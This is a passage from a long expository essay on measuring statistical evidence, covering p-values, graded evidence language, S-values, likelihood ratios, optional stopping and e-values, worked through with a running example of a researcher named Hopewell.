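A frequentist can object to all of these calculations, since f is fixed. Casella and Berger write that the phrase "the probability that H0 is true" has no meaning within frequency theory, so on this view there is no such probability for a p-value to overstate. *Do P-Values Exaggerate the Evidence?* (2020) replies to the charge by asking what "overstating" the evidence could mean. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog, says that significance testers have good reason to object to priors that turn a highly significant result into no evidence against the null hypothesis, or even evidence for it.

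The objection answers the charge that the p-value is a bad estimate of a posterior probability, since the p-value was never meant to be one. But accepting it also means accepting that a frequentist test can't measure how unlikely a hypothesis is. Berger and Sellke complained that people run tests to find out whether hypotheses are true, and that few of them learn from textbooks how weak the evidence from p = 0.05 can be.

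The Bayesian answer starts from a different meaning of probability, which Edwards and colleagues define as a measure of the opinions of ideally consistent people. If someone has tossed a coin and covered it, the coin is already either heads or tails, but a person who can't see it may sensibly accept an even bet. In the same way, f can be fixed while Hopewell's knowledge of it is incomplete. Consistency, which Bayesians call coherence, constrains his opinions. If he gave "f = 0" and "f is not 0" a probability of 0.6 each, he would be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar, and he would lose 20 cents whatever the truth. Lindley (1990) argued in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* that Wald's theory of decisions leaves out coherence, and that adding it leads to the Bayesian view.

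Coherence constrains how Hopewell changes his opinions but not which ones he starts with. The reader who ended with a probability of 0.20 for f = 0 and the one who ended with 0.71 were both coherent. Frequentists who want scientific reports that don't depend on the reader can fairly object to this. A Bayesian can answer that the readers already disagreed before the experiment, and that reporting a p-value of 0.089 hides their disagreement without resolving it.

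Berger and Sellke tried to argue in terms frequentists accept by imagining an astronomer who looks back through years of tests whose correct answers are now known. About half of the null hypotheses were true. The astronomer picks out the tests where z was between 1.96 and 2, just past the 5% cut-off. In the long run, the null hypothesis will have been true in at least 22% of these tests, no matter how the true effects varied in the tests where it was false. A frequentist can accept this figure because it is an ordinary frequency.

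But Hopewell has no such records. Even if he did, he would need to decide whether his hypothesis belongs with all the null hypotheses that psychologists test or only with those that follow from a successful theory, and the second group might contain many more true ones. Berger and Sellke proposed that researchers show how the Bayes factor or the posterior probability changes over a wide range of priors, so that readers can find the result for their own prior. Hopewell could do this with a graph, but it would not give him a single probability for f = 0 that every reader must accept.

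## Reporting graded evidence against a single hypothesis

Some critics of verdicts would keep the p-value and change how researchers describe it, instead of reporting posterior probabilities. Hopewell would still calculate 0.089 for f = 0, but he would describe it as a degree of evidence against that hypothesis, and he would not need a prior.

### The campaign against "significant"

In 2014 George Cobb, a retired professor of mathematics and statistics, asked on a forum of the American Statistical Association why so many colleges taught p = 0.05. He answered that scientists and journal editors still used it because they had learned it at college. The association had not previously taken positions on specific statistical practices, but its board decided to issue a statement on this one. Wasserstein and Lazar recall that the experts who worked on it fairly easily found points of both agreement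 and intense disagreement.

In the statement, approved in January 2016, the association advised researchers not to base conclusions or decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It added that a p-value is not a good measure of evidence "by itself", and that one near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis. The drafters had argued at some length over these claims about evidence. To keep the statement simple, they left out power and alternative hypotheses, although some of them objected. Without an alternative hypothesis, a reader can't work out why a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence.

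In a 2019 editorial, Wasserstein, Lazar and Allen Schirm went further and recommended that researchers stop using "p < 0.05" and "statistically significant". Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) made a similar appeal in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, a *Nature* comment with more than 800 signatories. They objected to using p-values to decide whether a result supports or refutes a scientific hypothesis, but they did not want to ban them. In a passage that Lifeboat (2019) reposted, they accepted that a factory might use a p-value to check a process against a quality standard.

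Wasserstein was the association's executive director, so readers could easily take the editorial for official policy. The president, Karen Kafadar, convened a task force, and the association reprinted its report as *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*. According to *Thoughts on "The American Statistical Association President's Task Force Statement"* (2021), a post on Gelman's blog, the task force members wanted to make clear that p-values and significance tests, properly used, "are important tools that should not be abandoned".

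Hennig (2022), in *Comment on D. Mayo*, thought the 2016 statement was valuable because most statisticians could accept it, but that the 2019 editorial was damaging because it told people to abandon methods that many statisticians use and defend. Berner and Amrhein (2022) reported that many journals had by then published editorials or revised their guidelines to play down significance.

The matter was still unsettled in 2026, when Ashley Naimi, an epidemiologist, argued in *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* that reformers should stop seeking a universal significance threshold, while Tomek and colleagues urged researchers to run an extra test.

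### Weak, moderate and strong

*Rewriting results sections in the language of evidence* (Muff, Nilsen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that ecologists and evolutionary biologists replace "significant" with a scale of words for the strength of evidence. The proposal follows a suggestion in a medical statistics textbook by Martin Bland.

| p-value | Evidence against the null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | Little or none |
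| 0.05 to 0.1 | Weak |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | Moderate |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Strong |
| Below 0.001 | Very strong |

(The cut-offs are not peculiar to them. *About interpreting P-values*, a textbook chapter, has the same four with slightly different words.)

Robert O'Hara, one of Muff's co-authors, recommends in *Why p-values should be interpreted as more than p-values* (2021) that, for example, instead of writing that the effect of x on y "was significant (P = 0.03)", a researcher should write that there was "(only) moderate evidence" of a positive or negative effect, and give its estimated size and the p-value. By this approach, Hopewell would write that there was weak evidence that the manipulation has a positive effect on learning (8.5 points, p = 0.089). This is more informative than "non-significant", and it doesn't suggest that he found nothing.

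The scale has four cut-offs where the usual test has one, and Hopewell's result is close to two of them. His two-sided p-value of 0.089 is weak evidence, but his one-sided p-value of 0.045 would be moderate. If he estimates the standard error from his own data, as in Rozeboom's version, the two-sided p-value is 0.105, which is little or no evidence. Hennig points out that language is discrete, so anyone who interprets a p-value in words relies on thresholds, at least implicitly. That seems right, but the thresholds matter less with five grades than with two. A result just short of "moderate" is still called "weak" instead of being reported as "no effect", as often happens to results just short of "significant". Readers who distrust the grade can also check the exact p-value beside it.

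The bottom grade, "no evidence", is the least satisfactory. O'Hara's example for p = 0.53 reads "There was no evidence that x has an effect on y", which many readers will take to mean that x has no effect. Lakens (2021), in *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values*, objects that Muff and colleagues would describe p = 0.168 as no evidence, even though three identical studies with that p-value, all with effects in the same direction, are together enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Their combined p-value is about 0.017, which would be graded as moderate evidence.

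Dushoff, Kain and Bolker (2018), in *I can see clearly now*, suggested the smaller change of replacing "significant" with "clear". They think that in most biological studies the null hypothesis is not exactly true, and that a test shows whether the researchers could see the effect, usually whether they could tell its direction. They rewrote a published statement that toxins "have no effect on behaviour" to say that the effects "are statistically unclear". They point out that it sounds awkward to say that someone "showed that the effect is statistically unclear". The awkwardness is useful because it discourages people from presenting a failure to see an effect as a discovery.

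The word "clear" suits Hopewell's case, since he cannot tell whether the manipulation helps or harms. But it keeps the 5% threshold, and with it some of the old mistakes. In one of Dushoff and colleagues' examples, hepatitis C among people with HIV was clearly associated with low bone density in women (odds ratio 2.99, interval 1.33 to 6.74) but not in men (1.26, 0.75 to 2.10). The original researchers then asked why it affected women and not men, which Dushoff and colleagues call premature. A direct comparison of the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference between women and men is also unclear. A reader told only that the effect was clear in women and unclear in men could still assume, as the researchers did, that the effect differs between them.

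### Compatible with the data

In *Rewriting results in the language of compatibility*, Amrhein and Greenland (2022) replied to Muff and colleagues that "evidence" is a loaded and disputed word. They particularly disliked "strong evidence for" an association, because a p-value only indicates how much information there is *against* the hypothesis tested. They would rather describe possible effects as more or less compatible with the data, given the statistical model, with larger p-values indicating greater compatibility. They would also call the 95% interval a "compatibility interval".

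Oregon State University's *Example language for writing up statistical results* (2019) reprints a model sentence from the comment in *Nature*. A study of anti-inflammatory drugs had estimated a 20% increase in the risk of a heart rhythm disorder. The model sentence gives that estimate, then adds that anything from a 3% decrease to a 48% increase "is also reasonably compatible with our data, given our assumptions".

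Hopewell could likewise write that he estimates a gain of 8.5 points, and that differences from −1.3 (a small loss) to 18.3 (a large gain) are also reasonably compatible with his data, given his assumptions. His committee would then see that a gain of 17 points is exactly as compatible with the data as no gain, because both are 8.5 points from the estimate. The usual test of f = 0 doesn't show this. *Commentary on Debates and Perspectives Paper* uses the term "nullism" for the habit of testing only the hypothesis of no effect and neglecting reasonable alternatives.

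Saying that data are compatible with a hypothesis is a modest claim. If the standard error had been 50, his interval would have run from about −90 to 107 points, and nearly every theory of learning would have been compatible with his data. A commenter on the blog post *4 different meanings of p value and how my thinking has changed* (2024) notes that even a p-value of 1 does not confirm a hypothesis, and traces this cautious use of the word "compatibility" to Karl Pearson and Fisher.

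Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, criticizes writers who now turn compatibility into a verdict by calling values inside the interval compatible and values outside it incompatible. This is the old accept and reject under new names, and it brings back the jump at the cut-off. In Hopewell's case, f = −1.2 would be called compatible and f = −1.4 incompatible, although their p-values are 0.052 and 0.048.

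Rovetta would therefore avoid "incompatible", a word he had used in earlier work, because it suggests that the data could not have occurred under the hypothesis, when every result on a bell curve is possible. He also thinks that people naturally hear negative terms as all or nothing. In a search of medical titles and abstracts, he found that writers attached words of degree to "significant" about 12 times as often as to "non-significant". Reformers disagree about "incompatible", however, since the 2016 statement describes p-values as showing how incompatible data are with a model.

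Despite their objections, Amrhein and Greenland thought that Muff's scale would do more good than harm. Researchers publish too few of their non-significant results, and might publish more if they could call them weak evidence. Amrhein and Greenland also thought it helped that "evidence" is a vague word, since it doesn't suggest the mathematical rigour that "significance" and "confidence" do.

### S-values

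P-values are awkward to compare. The step from 0.94 to 0.91 is the same size as the step from 0.04 to 0.01, but the first hardly matters and the second is substantial. The S-value, or surprisal, puts them on a more even scale:

s = −log₂(p)

Evidence against the hypothesis is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the p-value. A drop in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits, while a drop from 0.94 to 0.91 adds about 0.05.

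The easiest way to understand an S-value is to compare it with a run of heads from a fair coin. The probability of 4 heads in 4 tosses is 1/16, so someone who suspects that a coin favours heads, and then sees it land heads four times in a row, has 4 bits of information against its fairness. Hopewell has 3.5 bits against f = 0, so his result is a little more surprising under that hypothesis than 3 heads in 3 tosses of a fair coin, and a little less surprising than 4 in 4.

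| True difference, f | p-value | Bits against it |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 0.089 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| 17 | 0.089 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 5.5 |

His data contain almost no information against the rival theory's prediction of 10 points and only a little against the prevailing theory's prediction of 0. The 95% interval contains the values with less than 4.3 bits of information against them. A result at the 5% threshold is therefore only slightly more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin, which is weaker evidence than the term "statistically significant" suggests.

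Adding up the bits from several experiments doesn't work, though the word "information" might suggest it, because an S-value is never negative. Even if f is 0, an experiment like Hopewell's will give an average of 1.4 bits against that hypothesis, so ten of them would give about 14 bits against a hypothesis that is true. Lakens's three studies, each with p = 0.168, have 2.6 bits each, or 7.7 in total, but the combined analysis gives 5.9.

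Each S-value measures the data against a single hypothesis, so a reader can't subtract one S-value from another to find which hypothesis the data favour, or by how much. Hopewell has 3.1 more bits against 0 than against 10, which corresponds to a factor of 8.6, but the likelihood ratio is only 4.1.

### Distance from a hypothesis

Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, argues that there are two kinds of p-value, and that many criticisms of p-values as measures of evidence apply to only one. A divergence p-value describes how far the data are from what we would expect under a hypothesis and its background assumptions. A decision p-value is the smallest alpha at which a Neyman–Pearson rule would reject the hypothesis. Both are 0.089 for Hopewell's test of f = 0, and such agreement is why textbooks seldom distinguish them.

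They can differ when the hypothesis covers a range of values. Suppose Hopewell regards any effect of up to 5 points in either direction as small, and tests the hypothesis that f is between −5 and 5. The standard rule is the most powerful one among those that reject the hypothesis at least as often when it is false as when it is true. It rejects when d is far enough from zero in either direction, and its rate of false rejection is highest when f is 5 or −5. If f is 5, d will be above 8.5 in 24.2% of experiments and below −8.5 in another 0.3%, so the decision p-value for the range is 0.245. But the p-value for f = 5 alone is 0.48.

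This is absurd as a description of the data. The range includes f = 5, so the data can't be closer to f = 5 than to the range. If Hopewell had found a difference of 14 points, the p-values would be 0.036 for the range and 0.072 for f = 5. At the 5% level, he would then reject the claim that f is between −5 and 5 without rejecting the claim that f is 5.

Greenland requires that a divergence p-value never be lower for a hypothesis than for a special case of it. The range would then get a p-value of 0.48, the same as the best-fitting value in it. He also requires a p-value of 1 when the data match the hypothesis perfectly. The decision version is sound as a rule for acting, since it keeps to its error rate and has more power than the coherent version.

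Greenland was replying in part to Michael Lavine's article "P-values Don't Measure Evidence". Lavine (2023), in *Comments on Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, agreed that the distinction between divergence and decision p-values is useful. Greenland thinks a p-value captures only one dimension of the evidence against a hypothesis, and compares evidence to clothing size, because a waist measurement alone is not enough to choose trousers that fit.

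Naimi restated the distinction in 2026 in geometric terms, using a plot of the average outcome in the treated group against the average in the placebo group. If the treatment does nothing, and everything else about the trial worked, the trial's point on this plot should fall near the diagonal line where the two averages are equal. The p-value reflects the distance from the point to the line. A large distance can come from a treatment effect or from a failed assumption.

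He gives the example of a trial of tofacitinib, a drug for a painful form of arthritis of the spine. Patients rated their own improvement and were not supposed to know whether they were taking the drug. But it has noticeable side effects, so some may have guessed that they were taking it and reported feeling better for that reason. A small p-value would then correctly measure distance from the line but be a poor reason to believe the drug works.

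### Equal p-values from unequal experiments

Lakens objects to grading p-values at all, because the strength of the evidence also depends on the power of the test. He compares two tests that both give p = 0.168. If the first has 50% power against some effect, the result is slightly more probable if the effect is real than if the null hypothesis is true (by about 1.1 to 1, on the normal curve). If the second has 99% power, the same p-value favours the null hypothesis by about 53 to 1. Even p = 0.04, which is moderate evidence against the null hypothesis on Muff's scale, would favour the null hypothesis by about 3 to 1 in the second test.

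O'Hara replied that researchers usually have an alternative in mind, even if they don't state it, and that all his group's examples mention one. But the alternative in those examples is only that x has some effect on y, and Lakens's ratios depend on how large the effect is.

The student with a hundred times as many subjects as Hopewell got the same p-value, so on Muff's scale both have weak evidence of an effect, and both have 3.5 bits of evidence against f = 0. But Hopewell has 0.4 bits against f = 10, while the student has about 246 bits.

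In both experiments, though, the data are 4.24 times as probable under the best-fitting value of f as under f = 0. Amrhein and Greenland give this link between p-values and maximum likelihood ratios as one of their reasons for tolerating Muff's scale. Equal p-values in experiments like these therefore do mean that the *most* the data could count against f = 0 is the same. Compared with a particular rival value, the data can count against f = 0 far less than that, or even favour it.

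This doesn't affect the descriptive reading of p-values, but it makes the verbal scale harder to justify. Hopewell can say that his data are 1.70 standard errors from f = 0, whatever the alternative. But when he writes "weak evidence that the manipulation has an effect", he is making a claim about the alternative that the p-value alone doesn't justify. Reporting the estimate and the interval, as most of these reformers advise, solves much of this problem because the reader can see which effects are compatible with the data.

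### When someone has to decide

Reporting graded evidence leaves the decision for later. In an online discussion that Schwartz (2021) started, one reader singled out the task force's remark that "Thresholds are helpful when actions are required". The reformers mostly accept that someone has to decide, but they object to using the same threshold for everyone.

Naimi's second trial shows why. It tested whether low-dose aspirin helped women who had lost one or two pregnancies to have a live birth. Aspirin is cheap and fairly safe, and doctors had been prescribing it for this purpose for nearly a decade without good evidence that it worked. A false rejection would have done little harm, so the researchers could have accepted a higher alpha and recruited fewer women. Naimi estimates that recruiting 200 fewer would have saved about $1.6 million. Tofacitinib, by contrast, can cause serious infections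 and cancer, so its trial called for a much lower alpha. Yet both teams planned their trials with a two-sided alpha of 0.05.

Anyone who uses S-values to make decisions also has to choose a threshold. In *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025), Rovetta asks how many heads in a row would make him suspect that a coin is biased. He might settle for 4 or 5 if he were merely curious, but he might want 7 or 8 if a false accusation would have serious consequences. He describes this choice as a continuous extension of choosing alpha.

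He also imagines a company that estimates a risk ratio of 0.63 for a severe side effect of its drug, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.00. This gives more than 4 bits of evidence (about 7, when calculated) against the hypothesis that the drug raises the risk by 20%. Rovetta thinks that whether this is enough depends on the consequences of going ahead with a dangerous drug or abandoning a safe one, and on how much the company trusts its assumptions.

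When the costs are known, a fixed threshold in bits works no better than a fixed significance level. The company in Gelman's example would need about 1 bit of evidence against "no benefit" if its estimate were very imprecise and about 22 bits if it were very precise. When costs and benefits are unclear, Gelman recommends considering all the available results and the hypotheses of interest, without first screening for significance.

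Lakens would keep the threshold but change how researchers report the result. He suggests that a researcher who gets a p-value below alpha can say she will act as if there is an effect until new data prove her wrong, using a procedure whose maximum error rate she finds acceptably low. This is close to what Neyman meant by rejection, and it doesn't describe how strong the evidence is.

Rovetta thinks that a single study should usually describe the data and leave judgements about practical use until there is evidence from several sources. That is good advice for a school thinking of retraining its teachers. But some decisions have to be made before then, such as whether to look for more evidence.

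## Reporting evidence for one hypothesis over another

Hopewell and the student who had a hundred times as many subjects got the same p-value, but his data favour f = 10 over f = 0, while hers count overwhelmingly against f = 10. Some statisticians and philosophers conclude that data can only be evidence for one hypothesis over another, so it makes no sense to grade the evidence against a hypothesis on its own.

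### The law of likelihood

In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking turned this view into a principle called the law of likelihood. If the observed data are more probable under hypothesis A than under hypothesis B, they are evidence for A over B, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards (not the Edwards who wrote with Lindman and Savage) and the statistician Richard Royall later built accounts of inference on this law. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe this school as a rival to the Bayesians, whom its members thought too subjective, and to the users of error rates, whom they thought too concerned with decisions.

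In his 1997 book *Statistical Evidence*, Royall separated three questions to ask after an experiment: how strongly do the data support one hypothesis over another, what should I believe, and what should I do? Hopewell can answer the first with his likelihood ratio of 4.06 in favour of f = 10 over f = 0. What to believe also depends on the prior odds, which is why one reader ended up giving f = 0 a probability of 0.20 and another 0.71. What to do also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

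This explains much of the old disagreement. Neyman's theory was about what to do, Jeffreys's was about what to believe, and Fisher wanted to know what evidence the data provide. On Royall's view, a p-value can't measure that evidence because it involves only one hypothesis. *Likelihoods*, another chapter of Lakens's online textbook, quotes two later members of the school, Taper and Lele, who were blunter: "We do not care what you believe, we barely care what we believe". They were interested in what a scientist can show.

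Royall called a ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 strong. To give these numbers meaning, he imagined two urns, one with only white balls and the other with half white and half black. Someone draws balls from one urn, putting each back before drawing the next. Each white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so 8 corresponds to three white balls in a row and 32 to five. Hopewell's evidence is about as strong as drawing two white balls in a row.

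The law also applies to verdicts of "reject" or "fail to reject". Suppose six studies each have a power of 80% and an alpha of 5%, and three of them reject the null hypothesis. A rejection is 16 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't, while a failure to reject is only 4.75 times as probable if the effect isn't real as if it is. *Likelihoods* calculates that, provided nobody has hidden any other studies, the six results together favour a real effect by 38 to 1, even though most people would call them mixed.

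A large ratio can still mislead someone who forgets that it compares only two hypotheses. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, the data favour a 30% chance of heads over an 80% chance by about 800,000 to 1, although a fair coin explains them far better than either. If Hopewell had found a difference of 30 points, his ratio would have been 22,000 to 1 in favour of f = 10, even though 30 is four standard errors from 10. Using Fisher's kind of test, he would have seen that neither theory fitted. A likelihoodist would have to consider more hypotheses to notice this.

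### Publishing the likelihood function

A paper can cover more hypotheses by publishing the ratio for all of them. In *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, a dialogue on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that scientific papers give the raw data together with a likelihood function. This is a curve showing how probable the data are under each hypothesis in some family.

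His example is a coin that lands HHHHHT, which stands for six people choosing between cookies with green and red sprinkles. To calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, we have to know why the experimenter stopped after six tosses. If she had planned six tosses, 14 of the 64 possible sequences are at least as lopsided as hers, so p = 0.22. If she had planned to stop at the first tail, the chance of needing six or more tosses is 1 in 32, so p = 0.03. The same six tosses are therefore significant under the second plan but not under the first.

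Under either plan, the likelihood function is b⁵(1 − b), the probability that a coin with probability b of landing heads produces this exact sequence.

| Chance of heads | Probability of HHHHHT | Ratio to a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.01% | 1/146 |
| 1/2 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 5/6 | 6.7% | 4.3 |
| 9/10 | 5.9% | 3.8 |

Yudkowsky thinks an experimenter should never report a posterior probability. She may not know of all the other relevant evidence, and a paper published the following week could change that probability. Her job is to contribute her own data, and readers can apply their own priors.

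Likelihood ratios are also easy to combine. If one experiment favours A over B by 4 to 1 and an independent one does so by 9 to 1, together they favour A by 36 to 1, whereas p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 do not combine into a p-value of 0.0005. No result counts as a failure. Six heads in ten tosses favour a fair coin over a 5/6 coin by 3.8 to 1, which is as informative as a similar ratio in the other direction. Likelihood curves can also show a conflict between studies that readers could miss if they saw only whether each result was significant. Suppose two studies of Hopewell's manipulation, each with a standard error of 1, found differences of 3 and 10 points. Both would be significant, so a reader might count two successes. But the single value that best fits both studies, 6.5, makes the combined data about 200,000 times less probable than if the true difference in each study were the one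 it found.

The proposal would change little for Hopewell, since anyone who knows his difference and standard error can already draw his likelihood function. It is a bell curve centred on 8.5 with a standard deviation of 5. The values of f whose likelihood is within a factor of 8 of the peak run from −1.7 to 18.7 points, which is almost his 95% interval. A researcher with small counts or skewed data has more reason to publish the curve, because readers couldn't reconstruct it from an estimate and a standard error. Publishing the raw data is useful too, because the curve covers only one family of hypotheses. For example, a reader can't use b⁵(1 − b) to test whether people copied each other's choice of cookie.

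### A rival that always fits

The law of likelihood does not cover composite hypotheses such as "f is not 0", because they don't give the data a single probability. A Bayesian would average over a prior. Likelihoodists who don't want to do that can use the generalised likelihood ratio, which compares the best-fitting value under each hypothesis. For Hopewell, the likelihood ratio for f = 8.5 against f = 0 is 4.24.

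With this method, the ratio can never favor f = 0, because the best-fitting value always fits at least as well. The bias accumulates if people multiply the ratios from separate experiments. Suppose f really is 0 and ten students each compare it with whatever value fits their own data best. More than half the time, the product of their ratios will be over 100 to 1 against f = 0.

Yudkowsky's dialogue gives an extreme version of this problem. Any sequence of 20 tosses is about a million times more likely if someone rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence than if the coin is fair. Yudkowsky answers that it takes 20 bits to describe what the coin is rigged to do, so the rigging hypothesis should start out at least a million times less plausible. This would not apply if somebody had written down the sequence beforehand and handed it over in an envelope.

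That is a good answer to the question of what to believe. Royall could accept it too, because he allowed that evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis that remains incredible. But then a reader who sees only "a million to one" can't tell a successful prediction from a hypothesis made up to fit the data. Birnbaum's confidence concept required that a method seldom find strong evidence against a true hypothesis, and searching for the best-fitting rival breaks this requirement. The danger is much smaller for a rival chosen in advance, as f = 10 was.

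### How often strong evidence misleads

If Hopewell reports every ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence, someone used to error rates will ask how often he will do so when f is 0.

The answer is at most one time in eight, in any experiment that compares two simple hypotheses. To see why, take all the results that are at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0. Their total probability under H1 cannot exceed 1, so their total probability under H0 cannot exceed 1/k:

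P(likelihood ratio ≥ k, if H0 is true) ≤ 1/k

Royall made this bound central to his defence of likelihood methods. Misleading evidence is usually much rarer than the bound allows. When the data follow a bell curve with a known standard error, the chance of a misleading ratio is at most 2.1% for ratios of 8 or more and 0.4% for ratios of 32 or more, however far apart the two hypotheses are.

Weak evidence is the greater risk for Hopewell. He needs a difference of at least 10.2 points for a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of f = 10, and a difference below −0.2 for a ratio of 8 in favour of f = 0. Whichever hypothesis is true, half of all such experiments will fall between these cutoffs and produce only weak evidence. With a little over twice as many subjects, about a fifth would produce weak evidence.

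The bound applies to a single comparison that the researcher chose beforehand and will report whatever the result. If Hopewell tries ten useless manipulations and publishes only the one with the highest ratio, he has a 19% chance of publishing a ratio of 8 or more. Yudkowsky says the only way to deceive a reader with likelihood functions is to lie about the data or leave some out. That is a large exception, because a journal that rejects dull results leaves data out even if nobody lies.

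### Stopping when the data look good

Researchers often look at their data before deciding whether to collect more. If Hopewell tested f = 0 at the 5% level five times, once after each 20% of his subjects, and stopped at the first significant result, his rate of false rejection would be 14%. If he could keep adding subjects and testing indefinitely, he would be certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

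The likelihood ratio for a given set of data doesn't depend on the experimenter's reason for stopping. If one hypothesis is true, the chance that the ratio ever reaches k in favour of the other is at most 1/k, even if he checks after every observation. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved a general form of this in 1939. The bound limits the risk that alarms critics, who fear that he could continue until he gets the ratio he wants. The Bayesian in Yudkowsky's dialogue once had the same worry and wrote a program to check it, and a friend of his later did the same. The friend's program tossed a simulated fair coin up to 300 times and checked after every toss for a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. It found one in 1.4% of runs. With unlimited tosses, the figure would have been a little under 5%.

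So a stubborn experimenter can increase his chance of strong misleading evidence, but only up to a limit. For the limit to hold, he must also choose the rival hypothesis beforehand. If he can compare the fair coin with whichever bias fits the data best at the time, he can reach any ratio he likes by continuing long enough.

Using p-values without a fixed plan can lead to stranger results. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1. The researchers tell their boss only that the result is "promising but not conclusive", and he offers to pay for 30 more patients. Then he hears the p-value and cancels the offer. The trial ends with 50 patients, as planned, but its p-value is no longer valid, because with slightly different data the trial would have included 80.

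They also retell a story by John Pratt about an engineer who measures the voltages of electron tubes. A statistician analyses the readings, then learns that her voltmeter goes no higher than 10. None of the readings was that high, but he says he must redo the analysis because some could have been. She reassures him that she had a better meter ready for higher voltages. The next day she discovers that the better meter was broken, and he says he must redo the analysis after all. She is astounded that a meter she never needed could make a difference.

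The engineer seems right about what her readings show. The statistician is also right that a broken meter changes how often his procedure would go wrong, which matters to anyone who has promised a particular error rate.

### E-values

The 1/k bound applies when both hypotheses are simple. Since about 2020, statisticians have been developing a wider class of measures, called e-values, that keep the bound and also work for composite hypotheses. An e-value E is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows.

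Chugg and colleagues explain the e-value, E, as the payout of a bet. Before the experiment, Hopewell pays $1 for a ticket that will pay $E once the data are in. If the null hypothesis is true, the ticket pays no more than $1 on average, so he can't expect a profit. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

The likelihood ratio is one such ticket. Under the null hypothesis, a result x occurs with probability p0(x) and pays p1(x)/p0(x), so it contributes p1(x) to the average payout. These contributions add up to 1 over all possible results, so the average payout is $1. Hopewell's likelihood ratio of 4.06 is therefore an e-value, and his $1 ticket paid $4.06.

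By Markov's inequality, a test that rejects the null hypothesis when E is at least 1/alpha has a false rejection rate of at most alpha. At the 5% level, E must be at least 20. If E reached 20 in more than 5% of experiments, its average would exceed 1, because E is never negative. Hopewell's likelihood ratio would reach 20 only at a difference of 12.5 points, so he does not reject f = 0.

The same ratio is an e-value for the composite null hypothesis that f is 0 or less, because its expected value, e^(0.4f), falls below 1 when f is negative. E-values can also be used with composite alternatives, because a weighted average of e-values is another e-value. When the null hypothesis is simple, every Bayes factor against it is therefore an e-value, whatever prior the analyst puts on the alternative. If Hopewell had assumed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, his e-value would have been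 1.4. A badly chosen prior makes a large e-value harder to get, but the limit on false rejection still holds.

He could also update the rival hypothesis as the data arrive. For the coin, he might set the probability of heads before each toss to (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which starts at 1/2. The sequence HHHHHT then gives an e-value of 1.5 against a fair coin. The ratio for the best-fitting coin was 4.3, and the difference is roughly what is lost by not knowing the bias in advance.

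E-values from successive independent studies can be multiplied. If Hopewell stakes his $4.06 on a second experiment, he still can't expect a profit if f is 0, even if he ran the second one only because the first looked promising. Two more differences of 8.5 points would bring him to 67, well past 20. The researchers with 50 patients could have accepted the boss's money without invalidating their evidence. When studies overlap, so that their results depend on each other in unknown ways, it is no longer safe to multiply the e-values, but it is safe to average them.

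An e-value can measure evidence against a null hypothesis without a rival that anyone believes. Chugg and colleagues give an example from testing random number generators. If a program such as zip can shorten a string of supposedly random bits by 10 bits, the e-value against true randomness is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Zip has found a pattern, but nobody thinks it describes how the generator works. Chugg and colleagues also show that some rival always gives a likelihood ratio at least as large as the e-value, but that rival may be only a mathematical device. This is a reasonable compromise with the law of likelihood. The calculation compares two hypotheses, but a large e-value can discredit the null hypothesis without supporting any particular rival. A small e-value need not support the null hypothesis, because the analyst may have made a poor bet.

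The choice of bet is also the main weakness of e-values as measures of evidence. A ticket that pays $20 when the one-sided 5% test rejects f = 0, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $1 if f is 0. With a difference of 8.5 points, this ticket pays $20, but the corresponding ticket for the two-sided test pays nothing. Hopewell therefore has e-values of 4.06, 20 and 0 from the same data, each valid if he chose that bet before seeing the data.

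One reason to prefer the likelihood ratio is that, if f is 10, it has the highest average growth, measured by its logarithm. The $20 ticket loses everything 36% of the time, and one loss leaves him no money to stake on later studies. But a reader who sees "E = 20" needs to know which bet it came from. Chugg and colleagues accept this objection and point out that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on choices. They compare all these measures on 21 criteria from the rival schools, and no measure meets them all.

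### Choosing the level after seeing the data

An analyst who plans a 5% test and gets p = 0.001 may not claim to have rejected the hypothesis at the 0.1% level, because Neyman–Pearson theory requires analysts to fix alpha in advance. Grünwald (2022) argues in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* that this leaves people unable to use strong results when circumstances change. For example, a company might find a 15-year-old report of two studies that rejected the hypothesis that a medicine is useless. Both studies used an alpha of 0.05 and got p-values below 0.01. The medicine was too expensive to make then but is cheap now, and the company would go ahead with it if alpha had been 0.01. The theory does not allow the company to treat the studies as if they had used that alpha, even though both p-values were below it.

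He shows with a vaccine example why this is unsafe. Suppose health officials want their average loss to be at most 1 unit if a vaccine doesn't work. Giving a useless vaccine to everyone over 60 would cost 20 units, to everyone over 40 would cost 100, and to the whole population 500. It seems natural to take these steps at p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, since each cost multiplied by its p-value is 1. But if the vaccine is useless, the average loss is

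(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

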